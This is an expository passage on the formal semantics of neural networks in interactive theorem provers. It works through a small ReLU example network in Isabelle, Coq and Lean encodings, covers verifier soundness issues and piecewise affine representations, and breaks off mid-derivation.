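# Formal semantics of neural networks in interactive theorem provers

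## Proof assistants, neural networks and what it means to verify one

A neural network is a function whose numerical parameters are fitted to data during training. Verifying one means proving that it has a stated property for every input in some range, which testing on samples cannot do. Most verification uses specialised programs called automated verifiers. A smaller line of research uses proof assistants, also called interactive theorem provers, which are programs in which people or other programs write definitions and proofs that the assistant checks step by step. The most relevant here are Isabelle/HOL, Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean.

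None of the three includes neural networks among its basic notions, so a user must define them in the assistant's logic. Every theorem about a network is then a theorem about that definition. The definition is called a formal semantics because it specifies exactly which mathematical function, the denotation, a network description stands for.

### Networks and verification queries

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer first applies an affine map: it multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. It then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The activation in most of what follows is ReLU, which is max(x, 0): it keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often has no activation, so a network with one hidden layer computes

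f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2.

The activations matter because a chain of affine maps is itself an affine map. Without a nonlinear activation such as ReLU, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can.

All the worked calculations to come use one very small network, which Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, use as their running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

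- z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and z2 = x2 − x1
- f1 = ReLU(z1) and f2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = 2·f2 − f1

In matrix form, W1 has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1), W2 is the single row (−1, 2), and the biases are zero. At the input (0, 1), z1 and z2 both equal 1, so both neurons output 1 and y = 2 − 1 = 1. At (1, 0), z1 is 2 and z2 is −1, so the neurons output 2 and 0, and y = −2.

The property to prove is that y is below 1.5 for every x1 and x2 in [0, 1]. The two evaluations are consistent with it, but they cover only two of the infinitely many points in the unit square. Even if the inputs can only be 32-bit floating-point numbers, there are about 10^18 pairs to try, and networks with more inputs have far more combinations.

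*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the general form of such a problem as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P is a condition on inputs and Q is a condition on outputs. Automated verifiers search for a counterexample to this claim. They take a verification query, which consists of the network, bounds on its inputs and a description of the *bad* outputs, and they look for an allowed input that produces one. For the example network, the bad outputs are y ≥ 1.5. If the verifier finds such an input, the answer is SAT, for "satisfiable", and the input is a counterexample. If there is none, the answer is UNSAT, and the property holds. The person writing the query has to negate the property by hand, and mistakenly writing y < 1.5 instead of y ≥ 1.5 can make the verifier report an input with a good output as a counterexample.

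The property that researchers check most often is local robustness: small changes to an input should make only small changes to the output. Cordeiro and colleagues define it around a chosen input x̂, with two small constants ε and δ:

for all x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

For the example network, let x̂ = (0, 1) and ε = 0.1, and measure distance by the largest change in any one coordinate. Moving to (0.1, 0.9) lowers y from 1 to 0.5, and no other point within ε of x̂ changes y by more. The network is therefore robust at x̂ for δ = 0.5 but not for δ = 0.4. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant for classifiers, which output one score per class. It requires the correct class to score higher than every other class on every input within ε of x̂.

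Stating robustness doesn't require knowing what the inputs mean, but other properties depend on the application. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Engineers wrote nine properties for it, one of which is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

### Why a verifier's answer leaves doubt

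A verifier's SAT answer is easier to trust than an UNSAT answer. SAT comes with an input, and anyone can run the network on that input to check the answer. To reach UNSAT, the verifier has to cover the whole input region by some mixture of algebra and case-splitting, and it normally gives the user no evidence that it did so correctly.

A great deal of code produces that word. Desmartin and colleagues considered proving a verifier correct directly, but judged this close to infeasible for Marabou, a widely used verifier that has become a complex multi-platform library. Some of the code is also closed-source. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools in first and second place, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, use the commercial optimiser Gurobi for part of their work, and that two others need MATLAB.

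The competition cannot fully check its entrants, because the right answers are usually not known beforehand. Organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false UNSAT is scored as correct. Something similar happened in 2023, when Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in its use of an external solver.

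Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples, each placed so that the usual search methods would miss it, and then ran the verifiers. A verifier that returns UNSAT on a planted instance has a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two modes, wrongly verified all nine planted instances of one network with an average-pooling layer. The cause was a shared library, auto_LiRPA, which silently assumed that the pooling window moves by exactly its own width. Two tools can therefore agree and both be wrong if they call the same code. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 19 of the 20 planted instances on vision transformers, for reasons that remain unknown. No tool made an error on the plain fully connected networks or on the ReLU convolutional networks without pooling, PyRAT and the 2024 version of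 Marabou made none at all, and the developers of auto_LiRPA have fixed their bug. These are good tools, and occasional bugs are roughly what one would expect of large programs, but they make it awkward to rest a safety argument on the tools' results.

Rounding is a separate problem because verifiers usually calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at nearly every step. The resulting error can exceed a narrow margin.

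The network that a verifier analyses may also differ from the one that is deployed. Most verifiers read a file in ONNX, a common format that stores a trained network as a graph of operators, while the deployed system runs some other program. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes the convolution operator, for instance, in a single sentence with no formula. The file also doesn't fix the order in which a machine adds floating-point numbers, and a different order can give a different sum. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) adds that some exporters record one run of the model, so the file omits any branch that run did not take. The gap appeared in practice at VNN-COMP 2025, where some submitted counterexamples listed outputs that differed from what the standard ONNX runtime computed on the same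 inputs. The organisers discarded the listed outputs and kept only the inputs.

### What the kernel does

A proof assistant reduces the amount of code that has to be right. In Lean, a user normally writes a proof with tactics, which are small programs that simplify, search or calculate. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that running the tactics produces an explicit term in the underlying logic, a complete record of the proof, which a small component called the kernel then checks. Tactics may have bugs, but if one produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it and the user has not proved anything false. Coq works in much the same way. Isabelle uses the "LCF approach", in which a theorem is a value of a protected data type. Only the kernel's functions, one for each basic rule of the logic, can create such a value, so even elaborate automation has to use those rules to produce a theorem.

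The kernel is also a program, so it could have a bug. Lean's proof terms can be exported, so other people can write their own kernels and recheck the same proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists four kernels that now ship with Lean in addition to the official one. Two of them are verified, and a third is partly verified.

### Whether a type can contain a dimension

Isabelle/HOL is based on higher-order logic, while Coq and Lean are based on dependent type theory. The difference that matters for neural networks is whether the type of a matrix can include its size.

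In higher-order logic a type can take other types as parameters, as in "list of reals", but it cannot take a number. The usual type of real matrices in Isabelle therefore covers every size. *Linear Programming in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) and Brucker and Stell's *Formalizing Neural Networks* (2026), the main Isabelle work on neural networks, both use functions that return the number of rows and columns of a matrix. Facts about sizes then appear as assumptions of lemmas, such as the assumption that two lists have equal length in a lemma about their vector sum. A lemma about the example network's shape would need the assumption that W2 has as many columns as W1 has rows, and anyone who uses the lemma has to prove that assumption.

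In dependent type theory, a type can depend on a number. George and colleagues define a tensor type in Lean that takes a shape as a parameter, so W1 has the type of 2-by-2 matrices and W2 has the type of 1-by-2 matrices. If someone composes the layers in the wrong order, Lean reports a type error before any proof begins. This is useful because shape errors are among the most common bugs in deep-learning code.

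Isabelle has a partial workaround. Its analysis library, following an idea of John Harrison's, indexes vectors by a finite *type* instead of by numbers up to n. A vector of length two is then a function from a type with exactly two elements. As *Applications of the Gauss-Jordan algorithm, done right* (2014) notes, adding vectors of different lengths is then a type error. But because the dimension is a type, no function in the logic can take the number 2 from a model file and return a two-element type. Layers of different widths also have different types, so they cannot be stored in an ordinary Isabelle list, the most natural representation of a network.

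For networks, the choice between a prover with dependent types and one without looks like a matter of convenience. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, exported one specification of a neural car controller to Agda and Coq, which have dependent types, and to Isabelle and Imandra, which do not. They proved the same safety theorem in all four. Sizes must be tracked in any of these provers, and the logic mostly determines whether they are tracked in the types or in the assumptions. Among mathematicians, Lean's developers claim in their FAQ that there is an "overwhelming consensus" for dependent types, though they are hardly neutral on the question.

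### Three grades of assurance

"Verified in a proof assistant" can mean at least three things, and they differ in what the reader still has to trust.

**A kernel-checked proof.** The kernel checks every step, including every multiplication. For the example network, a user could split the problem by the signs of z1 and z2 and derive y < 1.5 in each case. The reader trusts the kernel and the logic. This method is slow for larger networks, because kernels were designed to check inferences, not to carry out millions of multiplications.

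One approach is to verify a checker and run it as compiled code. The checker is a program that examines a network, perhaps with some supporting evidence, and returns true or false. The proof assistant checks, once, a theorem stating that whenever the program returns true, the network has the property being checked. After that, the program runs at full speed and produces no proof for each run, so the reader must also trust the compiler and everything that executes the compiled program.

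Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs a decision procedure, a program proved to give correct answers, in compiled code. The ordinary `decide` tactic evaluates the procedure by the rules of the logic, so it stays within the kernel-checked grade. Until 2026, the kernel itself called the compiler to get the result for `native_decide`. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced that the tactic would instead run the computation and, if the result is true, add that result to the logic as an axiom. Since version 4.29.0, each such computation has its own axiom with `_native` in its name, which users can list with `#print axioms`. An ordinary Lean proof shows at most three standard axioms there, so any extra ones are easy to spot.

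Using `native_decide` means trusting Lean's compiler, its runtime system (written in C++), and the code generator behind them. Lean also lets a programmer give a function a faster replacement that is used only in compiled code. The compiler does not require a proof that the two agree, so a single wrong replacement can let Lean accept a proof of a false statement.

Imandra, an industrial prover, also belongs in this grade, with a reservation. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) explains that its logic is a subset of the programming language OCaml, so every model is also an executable program. Desmartin and colleagues used this to write a checker for the certificates that Marabou can attach to its UNSAT answers. They proved the checker sound and ran it in the same language, with exact arithmetic instead of floating point. The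 reservation is that Imandra's theorems come from a large simplifier, an automated induction procedure and calls to the external solver Z3, with no small kernel underneath, so the soundness theorem depends on more code being correct than it would in Lean or Isabelle.

**The proof assistant can assume an outside verifier's answer.** The user runs an automated verifier, gets UNSAT, and enters the property into the proof assistant as an assumption. The kernel then checks only what follows from it. Daggitt and colleagues use a specialised solver for the claim about the network, and the proof assistant for the claim that *any* controller with that property keeps the car on the road. The second claim is a real theorem and may be hard to prove. But it does not apply to the network if the solver was wrong, and any of the verifier bugs described above could cause such an error. This grade is still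 much better than an informal argument, because the assumption is written down exactly and a later proof can replace it.

In Lean's list of axioms, a `native_decide` result and a bare assumption look similar because the kernel has accepted both without proof. The `native_decide` result, however, is backed by a theorem about the program that produced it, and an outside verifier has no such theorem.

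A proof of any grade can rest on a wrong definition. According to the Lean manual, the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the user intended. Suppose somebody enters the example network without the factor 2, so that y = f2 − f1. This y is never above zero on the input square, so the property y < 1.5 is still true. The kernel accepts the proof and no suspicious axiom appears, but the theorem is about a different network.

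## How a network is defined inside a proof assistant

A correct proof is useless if it is about the wrong network, so the form of the definition matters. Researchers have defined networks in proof assistants as plain formulas, lists of layers, graphs of neurons and graphs of tensor operations. The example network can be written in all four forms, but they differ in what a user can prove about networks in general, and in which mistakes the prover catches and when.

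### Deep and shallow embedding

The shortest way to define the example network is to write it as a function of the logic:

f(x1, x2) = 2·max(x2 − x1, 0) − max(2·x1 + x2, 0)

This is a shallow embedding. The prover treats f as an ordinary arithmetic expression, so its existing tools for linear arithmetic can prove f(x1, x2) < 1.5 after a case split on the two maxima. The drawback is that a proof can apply f to an input but cannot inspect its layers or weights, so users cannot write a procedure inside the logic that accepts any ReLU network and computes bounds on its outputs.

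A deep embedding represents the network as data and defines its formal semantics as an evaluation function, which takes that data and an input and returns the output. Brucker and Stell (2023), in *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, note that formal verification usually starts from source code in a language with a formal semantics, and that a trained network comes with neither. The deep embedding supplies the semantics, and users can then write programs that traverse the layers and prove once that such a program is correct for every network. However, each concrete network needs an extra proof step, because the prover has to unfold the evaluation function before it reaches any arithmetic. Brucker and Stell provide a proof method, `predict_layer`, that does this unfolding by simplification.

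In a deep embedding, different pieces of data can denote the same function. For example, one of the Isabelle models stores a learning rate in every neuron, but prediction never uses it, so two networks that differ only in their learning rates compute the same function.

Most of the published definitions mix the two styles. In the Isabelle models, a network contains only the names of its activation functions, and a separate table maps each name to a function in the logic. A program can compare names but not functions, and a user can add an activation without changing the definition of a network. The table may lack an entry for some name, so the definition of evaluation must allow for failure.

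### A graph of neurons

The first of the two Isabelle models follows the textbook picture of a network as circles joined by weighted arrows. A vertex is an input (`In`), an output (`Out`) or a `Neuron`, and each has a numeric identifier. A neuron also has a bias and the name of an activation function. An edge has a weight, a source and a target. The network consists of a finite directed graph of these vertices and edges, together with the activation table.

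Brucker and Stell require that identifiers in the graph be unique, that no two edges join the same pair of vertices in the same direction, and that every edge run from a smaller identifier to a larger one. The last condition rules out cycles. According to a comment in the source, this condition is not strictly necessary but makes termination easier to prove.

The example network takes six vertices and seven edges:

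- **Vertices:** inputs 0 and 1, ReLU neurons 2 and 3, neuron 4 with the identity as its activation, and output 5
- **Edges into the ReLU neurons:** 0→2 with weight 2, 1→2 with weight 1, 0→3 with weight −1, 1→3 with weight 1
- **Remaining edges:** 2→4 with weight −1, 3→4 with weight 2, 4→5 with weight 1

Neuron 4 is needed because the prediction function requires exactly one edge into each output vertex, so the output cannot do the final addition itself.

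Evaluation works backwards from the output edge. If an edge starts at an input, its value is the input times the edge's weight. If it starts at a neuron, the function computes the values of all edges into that neuron, adds them and the bias, applies the activation and multiplies by the edge's weight. At the input (0, 1), neuron 2 receives 0·2 + 1·1 = 1, so the edge 2→4 has the value −1. Neuron 3 also receives 1, so the edge 3→4 has the value 2. Neuron 4 adds these values to give y = 1, as before.

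Definitions at this level are easy to get subtly wrong. The function collects the values on the incoming edges in a *set*, which keeps only one copy of equal elements. At the input (0.5, 1), both edges into neuron 2 have the value 1, so a set of the values alone would be {1}, which sums to 1, but z1 is 2. Brucker and Stell avoid this error by pairing each value with the identifier of the neuron it came from, which keeps the two ones distinct.

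This model is also slow because it evaluates a neuron again for every edge that leaves it. In a fully connected network of width n, each further layer therefore multiplies the work by n. Writing the graph by hand is laborious too. Brucker and Stell need 43 edge definitions to encode a small network with nine inputs, seven neurons and four outputs.

### A sequence of layers

The second Isabelle model follows the machine-learning library TensorFlow, where a simple network is a list of layers. There are four kinds of layer. `In` and `Out` record only a name and a number of units. `Activation` adds the name of an activation function, and `Dense` adds weights and biases as well. In slightly simplified notation, the example network is:

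```
[ In    (units = 2),
  Dense (units = 2, act = ReLU,     bias = [0, 0], weights = [[2, 1], [-1, 1]]),
  Dense (units = 1, act = Identity, bias = [0],    weights = [[-1, 2]]),
  Out   (units = 1) ]
```

To evaluate a dense layer, the function multiplies the inputs by the corresponding weights in each row, adds the products and the bias, and applies the activation to the resulting list. The output of each layer becomes the input of the next. For the input [0, 1], the first dense layer returns [1, 1] and the second returns [1].

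The datatype does not fix how weights and biases are represented. Brucker and Stell use it once with lists of numbers, as above, and once with vectors and matrices from an Isabelle linear algebra library. They recommend the list version for verifying a particular network. Isabelle can compile functions that pair, multiply and sum lists, or simplify them step by step on concrete numbers. The matrix version replaces pairing and summing with a single vector-matrix product, so theorems of linear algebra apply to it directly, such as (v1 − v2)·A = v1·A − v2·A. Anyone bounding the distance between a network's outputs on two nearby inputs needs this identity at the start, and with lists they would first have to derive it from lemmas about pairs and sums.

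A user can work in either version because Brucker and Stell prove the two equivalent. They define a conversion from list networks to matrix networks and prove that a list network and its converted form give the same result, provided that the layer sizes fit each other and the input, and that every activation function returns a list as long as the one it received. A second theorem starts from a matrix network, and they also prove that converting a consistent network to the other form and back returns the original. These results hold for numbers from any commutative ring. The reals and the rationals are commutative rings, but floating-point numbers are not, because their sums depend on the order of addition.

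The link between the neuron graph and the layers is much weaker. The theory that connects them contains no theorem that a graph and a list of layers predict the same output, although according to the introduction to the formalization, the two models are proved semantically equivalent for networks that both can represent. The theory defines templates that add a layer's worth of edges to a graph, and contains proofs that the new edges have the right pattern, which for a dense layer connects every neuron on one side to every neuron on the other. The dense template accepts only one weight per new neuron, so it could not build even the first layer of the example network, where two neurons have the four weights 2, 1, −1 and 1. No theorem in that theory can therefore be used to transfer a property proved of a graph to the layered version.

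In Coq, Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023), in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq*, also chose a sequence. Their type `NNSequential` has an input length m and an output length n as arguments, and four constructors:

- `NNOutput` ends the sequence and passes its input on.
- `NNPlainLayer` consists of any Coq function from real vectors of length m to real vectors of some length h, followed by a network from h to n.
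- `NNPWALayer` has the same form, but the function must be piecewise affine and must come with an explicit list of its pieces. Affine maps and ReLU both qualify.
- `NNUnknownLayer` is a placeholder for a layer whose function nobody has specified. Evaluation fails when it gets there.

This is a deep embedding that allows shallow parts. Aleksandrov and Völlinger built the type so that a program over networks can read the pieces of a piecewise affine layer and compute with them. A sigmoid layer fits into `NNPlainLayer`, but a program can only apply it and can't inspect it.

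The earlier Coq model, from Bagnall and Stewart's *Certifying the True Error* (2019), was also a sequence, but it allowed only ReLU activations and used its own floating-point numbers. Bagnall and Stewart proved generalization bounds, which limit a network's expected error on data it has not seen, and extracted executable programs from their Coq definitions. Neither task requires a choice of activation functions. Aleksandrov and Völlinger kept the sequential structure, made the layers' functions into arguments, and switched to real numbers so that they could reason about gradients with Coq's analysis library Coquelicot. A new activation can therefore be passed to `NNSequential` as an argument, whereas adding one to the earlier model means changing the definition and repairing the proofs that depend on it.

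### Dimensions in types and in side conditions

If someone enters the last weight matrix of the example network as −1, forgetting the 2, the weights in the Isabelle list version become `[[-1]]`. Isabelle accepts the definition because the type of a list of lists doesn't depend on the lengths. Pairing [1, 1] with [−1] stops at the end of the shorter list, so plain evaluation at (0, 1) would return −1 instead of 1. The faulty network computes −f1, which is never positive, so y < 1.5 would still be provable, as it was with the missing factor 2 earlier.

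Brucker and Stell prevent this with a separate well-formedness condition. A dense layer that receives w numbers must have one bias and one row of weights per unit, exactly w weights in each row, and an activation listed in the table. The evaluation function checks this condition at every layer and returns `None`, Isabelle's value for "no result", if a layer violates it. With the missing weight, the row has length 1 while w is 2, so the result is `None` on every input.

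They then collect this condition and a few others, such as that the first layer is an `In` and the last an `Out`, into a locale, Isabelle's device for developing a theory under named assumptions. Inside the locale, they prove that evaluation succeeds exactly when the input has the right length. To use these results, a user has to prove the assumptions for their own network, which is impossible for the faulty one. Skipping this step is risky because the statement "whenever evaluation returns y, y is below 1.5" is true of a network on which evaluation never returns anything.

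Checking sizes at every layer takes time, so Brucker and Stell also define an evaluation function without the checks. They prove that it agrees with the checked version on consistent networks, and they use the unchecked version for generated code.

In the Coq model, the sizes are part of the types. With zero vectors b1 and b2 of lengths 2 and 1, the example network is:

```
Definition W1 : matrix 2 2 := [[2, 1], [-1, 1]].
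Definition W2 : matrix 1 2 := [[-1, 2]].
Definition net :=
  NNLinear W1 b1 (NNReLU (NNLinear W2 b2 (NNOutput (output_dim := 1)))).
```

`NNLinear` and `NNReLU` are shorthands for piecewise affine layers. If `W2` has type `matrix 1 1`, the part of the network that begins with `W2` accepts vectors of length 1, but `NNLinear W1 b1` needs a continuation that accepts vectors of length 2. Coq therefore reports a type error at the definition of `net`, before the user can state a theorem about the faulty network.

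However, nothing in the type of `NNOutput` forces its input and output lengths to be equal. Someone could write `output_dim := 2` in the last line, although W2 produces a single number, and Coq would accept it. Evaluation then relies on a customised identity function, `flex_dim_copy`, which has to return a vector of the declared length. The mismatch is possible because the two lengths are *parameters* of the type, and Coq requires every constructor to work for all values of a parameter. If they were *indices* instead, `NNOutput` could have the type "network from n to n". Proofs by cases would then have to deal with equations between lengths, a common nuisance in Coq, so the looser type may well have been a deliberate compromise.

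Neither approach catches an error that doesn't change the sizes. If someone enters W1 transposed, it is still a 2-by-2 matrix, but z1 becomes 2·x1 − x2 and z2 becomes x1 + x2. At (0, 1), the neurons then output 0 and 1, and y = 2, which violates the property. This mistake is easy to make. Even within the Isabelle development, the list version stores each neuron's weights in a row and the matrix version stores them in a column, so converting between them requires a transpose.

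Isabelle can also put sizes into types by using finite types as indices. Brucker and Stell do this for their proofs about Lipschitz continuity (a limit on how fast outputs can change as inputs change), because Isabelle's analysis library attaches a norm and a zero to a whole type and so can't work with a type that mixes matrices of all sizes. Layers of different widths cannot share an Isabelle list, so the evaluation function for these fixed-size layers accepts only square weight matrices of a single size. The example network fits only after padding W2 with a row of zeros, which changes the output to (y, 0).

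### Typed tensors and a graph of operators

TorchLean, the Lean framework, has sizes in types in one place and side conditions in another. In its tensor type, a shape is either `scalar` or `dim n s`, which stands for n copies of the shape s, and a tensor over a number type α has one of two forms:

- `scalar`: a single element of α, giving a tensor of shape `scalar`
- `dim`: a function from `Fin n` to tensors of shape s, giving a tensor of shape `dim n s`

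`Fin n` is the type of natural numbers below n. A vector of length 2 is a function defined only on 0 and 1, so it cannot be read out of bounds. The matrix W2 has the shape `dim 1 (dim 2 scalar)`. As in textbooks, entry i of a linear layer's output is b_i plus the sum over j of W_ij·x_j.

George and colleagues represent tensors as functions instead of arrays because this makes proofs short. To show that tensor addition is commutative, for example, one proves it for scalars and then, for `dim n s`, at each index separately, with no arithmetic on memory positions. But repeated updates make a tensor slow to evaluate, since each one wraps another function around the last. When this becomes a problem, TorchLean can rebuild the tensor as an array with the same entries.

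For verification, TorchLean translates a model into a graph, a step that George and colleagues call lowering. The vertices are operations on whole tensors instead of single neurons. Each node has an identifier, an operator such as `matmul` or `relu`, a list of the identifiers of its parents, and an output shape. Every parent must have a smaller identifier than its child. The example network becomes ten nodes:

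| Node | Operator | Parents | Shape | Value at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | input | none | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | constant W1 | none | 2 × 2 | W1 |
| 2 | constant b1 | none | 2 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | matmul | 1, 0 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | add | 3, 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| 5 | relu | 4 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| 6 | constant W2 | none | 1 × 2 | W2 |
| 7 | constant b2 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | matmul | 6, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | add | 8, 7 | 1 | 1 |

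Each operator τ has a denotation ⟦τ⟧, a function from tensors of certain shapes to a tensor of a certain shape. The denotation ⟦G⟧ of a graph G is the function computed by visiting its nodes in topological order (parents before children) and applying each node's operator to the values of the node's parents. Evaluation always terminates and computes each node once, however many later nodes use its value. The number type is a parameter, so the same graph has one denotation over the reals and others over floating-point numbers or intervals.

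In the graph, a node's shape is an ordinary field rather than part of its type, and its parents are stored as plain numbers, so Lean's type checker accepts a `matmul` whose parents do not fit. TorchLean therefore needs a separate check that the graph is well typed, and its evaluator can return an explicit error for a shape mismatch, much as the Isabelle evaluator returns `None`. The cause is similar to the one in Isabelle, since nodes with outputs of different shapes must all be stored in one array. Even with dependent types, a network represented as data that programs traverse still needs side conditions.

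A theorem about the graph is of little use to someone who wrote a program, unless the two compute the same function. The intended theorem is

eval(p, θ, x) = ⟦G⟧(P, x),

where p is the program, θ its parameters, x the input, and G and P the graph and the stored parameters that lowering produces. George and colleagues prove it for a restricted class of programs, which they call a first-order forward fragment. These programs only compute outputs (there is no training step), and they are data themselves: expressions built from inputs, linear layers, ReLU and similar operations. For every such program and every input, program and graph return the same tensor or the same error. Because the programs are data, a proof can treat one operation at a time and show that the nodes it adds refer only to earlier nodes and compute the right value.

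The theorem does not yet cover everything a user can write in TorchLean. An ordinary TorchLean model is a Lean function that works with any backend, such as one that executes operations immediately or one that records them as graph nodes. This is a shallow embedding, so there is no expression whose structure a proof can analyze. George and colleagues expect to need either a different encoding of programs or a parametricity argument, which would show, roughly, that a function written for all backends behaves the same with each. They leave both to future work.

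A related theorem covers immediate execution. For any one run of a program, there is a graph with the same intermediate values and gradients. The theorem applies to each run separately, so a program that branches on its input can have different graphs for different inputs. Anyone with a model outside the fragment has to either trust the lowering or treat the graph itself as the definition of the network.

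### Choosing between sequences and graphs

In a sequence of layers, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Many current architectures don't fit this structure. A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so the input has to remain available while the block runs. Attention, the central operation of transformers, also combines several values computed from the same input.

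Suppose the example network returned y + x1 instead of y. In the neuron graph, this takes one more edge, from input 0 to neuron 4 with weight 1. An operator graph can also express it, because a node may have any earlier node as a parent. A list of layers cannot express it directly, but one can add a third hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x1) and extend W2 to (−1, 2, 1), because x1 is never negative on the input square. An input that could have either sign would take two extra neurons, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The new network computes the right function but no longer has the layers of the original, so someone has to prove that the two agree. In `NNSequential`, one could also put the whole residual block into a single `NNPlainLayer`, but programs that work on networks could then not access its weights.

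File formats also tend to use graphs. Aleksandrov and Völlinger say that ONNX uses one because it is meant to be generic. A converter from ONNX to a sequential model must reject or restructure any file in which the data flow branches.

Proofs are easier when a network is defined as a sequence of layers. Removing the first layer from a list leaves a smaller network, so induction is straightforward and only has to track the current vector and its length. Induction on a graph is harder because removing a node may leave other nodes missing a parent. Any later node may also use any earlier value, so the induction hypothesis has to describe every value computed so far. In the Isabelle neuron graph, which consists of unordered sets of vertices and edges, even termination has to be justified. Brucker and Stell ensure it with a counter that starts at the number of edges and falls by one at each recursive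 call.

Aleksandrov and Völlinger expect a sequential Coq model to remain useful even if someone builds a graph-based one, and point out that Brucker and Stell's 2023 paper found the layered model superior for verification. This is convincing for plain feedforward networks, but less so for networks with residual connections. The comparison was also with a graph of single neurons, which is among the least convenient kinds of graph to reason about. TorchLean's operator graph stores its nodes in evaluation order, so proofs can still proceed along a list, which preserves much of the advantage of a sequence.

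TorchLean's graphs are finite and have no cycles, so they cannot directly express a loop whose length depends on the data. TorchLean represents a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly along a sequence of inputs, by writing out a fixed number of steps. A theorem about the resulting graph covers only input sequences of that length.

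## ReLU networks as piecewise affine functions

Verification queries concern whole regions of inputs, but an evaluation function gives a network's output at only one input at a time. A ReLU network can be described over a whole region because it is a piecewise affine function. Once the sign of every neuron's z is known, each ReLU acts either as zero or as the identity, and the network reduces to a single affine map. The input space therefore divides into finitely many polyhedra (regions with flat boundaries), and on each one f(x) = Mx + b for some fixed M and b. Many networks in use have this form, because ReLU has become the most common type of activation function, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*.

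Aleksandrov and Völlinger turned this observation into Coq definitions. They wrote a program that converts a network of their `NNSequential` type into a piecewise affine function, and proved that the function agrees with the network wherever the function is defined.

### Pieces and univalence

A linear constraint consists of a vector c and a number d, and a point x satisfies it if c·x ≤ d. A polyhedron is a finite list of constraints and contains the points that satisfy all of them. A piece of the function is a triple (P, M, b), where P is a polyhedron and the function equals Mx + b on P.

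The Coq type of piecewise affine functions, `PWAF`, is a record containing a list of pieces and a proof of univalence. Univalence means that whenever a point lies in the polyhedra of two pieces, both affine maps give the same value there. Without this proof, the list might assign two values to one input and so not define a function.

To evaluate a `PWAF` at x, Coq goes through the list, takes the first piece whose polyhedron contains x and computes Mx + b. Univalence guarantees that the order of the list doesn't affect the result. If no polyhedron contains x, then x is outside the function's domain and there is no result.

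ReLU on a single number takes two pieces:

- x ≤ 0, with M = 0 and b = 0
- −x ≤ 0, with M = 1 and b = 0

Textbooks usually split ReLU into the non-overlapping cases x < 0 and x ≥ 0. The Coq type has no strict inequalities, so both polyhedra contain 0. Some overlap is unavoidable, because two closed half-lines that cover the real line must share a point. Aleksandrov and Völlinger therefore prove that 0 is the only shared point and that both maps return 0 there.

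The type uses non-strict inequalities because linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, usually works with them. As a result, it excludes functions with jumps. For example, a step function that is 0 for negative inputs and 1 from zero upwards would need two closed pieces that both contain 0. One piece's map gives 0 there and the other's gives 1, so univalence cannot be proved. The type also excludes a triangle wave along the whole real line, which would need infinitely many pieces. It can represent every continuous piecewise affine function on real vectors with finitely many pieces.

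The mathematical literature uses a slightly stricter notion, the polyhedral subdivision, which is a finite set of polyhedra whose union is the domain and whose overlaps have empty interior. The `PWAF` record allows two pieces to overlap in a region with nonempty interior if they agree there, and it allows a piece to have an empty polyhedron. Neither makes the function wrong, but either can make the list of pieces longer than necessary.

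### Building a layer and chaining layers

A user could write out the pieces of ReLU by hand for one neuron, but a layer of ten neurons has 1,024 pieces. Aleksandrov and Völlinger therefore define two operations that build large functions from small ones and prove once that each operation preserves univalence.

If f takes the vector u and g takes the vector v, their concatenation f ⊕ g takes u stacked on v and returns f(u) stacked on g(v). Its pieces come from pairing each piece of f with each piece of g. The operation pads the constraints of f with zeros in the positions of v, and those of g with zeros in the positions of u, so each constraint still concerns only its own inputs. For each pair, it places the two matrices as diagonal blocks in a larger matrix with zeros elsewhere, and stacks the two bias vectors.

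Concatenating ReLU with itself gives the ReLU layer of the example network. Its four pieces are the quadrants of the (z1, z2) plane, and their matrices have diagonals (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Repeating the concatenation gives a layer of any width. Max pooling, which returns the largest of several inputs, can't be built this way because it doesn't split into separate functions of one input each. Its polyhedra have to be constructed directly.

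Composition chains two layers, f after g. A pair of pieces, one from each, applies at x if x lies in g's polyhedron and g's output lies in f's. The second condition is about g's output, so it has to become a condition on x. Substituting M_g·x + b_g into a constraint c·u ≤ d of f gives

(cᵀM_g)·x ≤ d − c·b_g.

This is again a linear constraint, which one can think of as the original constraint pulled back through g. The new polyhedron has all the constraints of g's piece plus the pulled-back constraints of f's piece. Its affine map follows from the same substitution:

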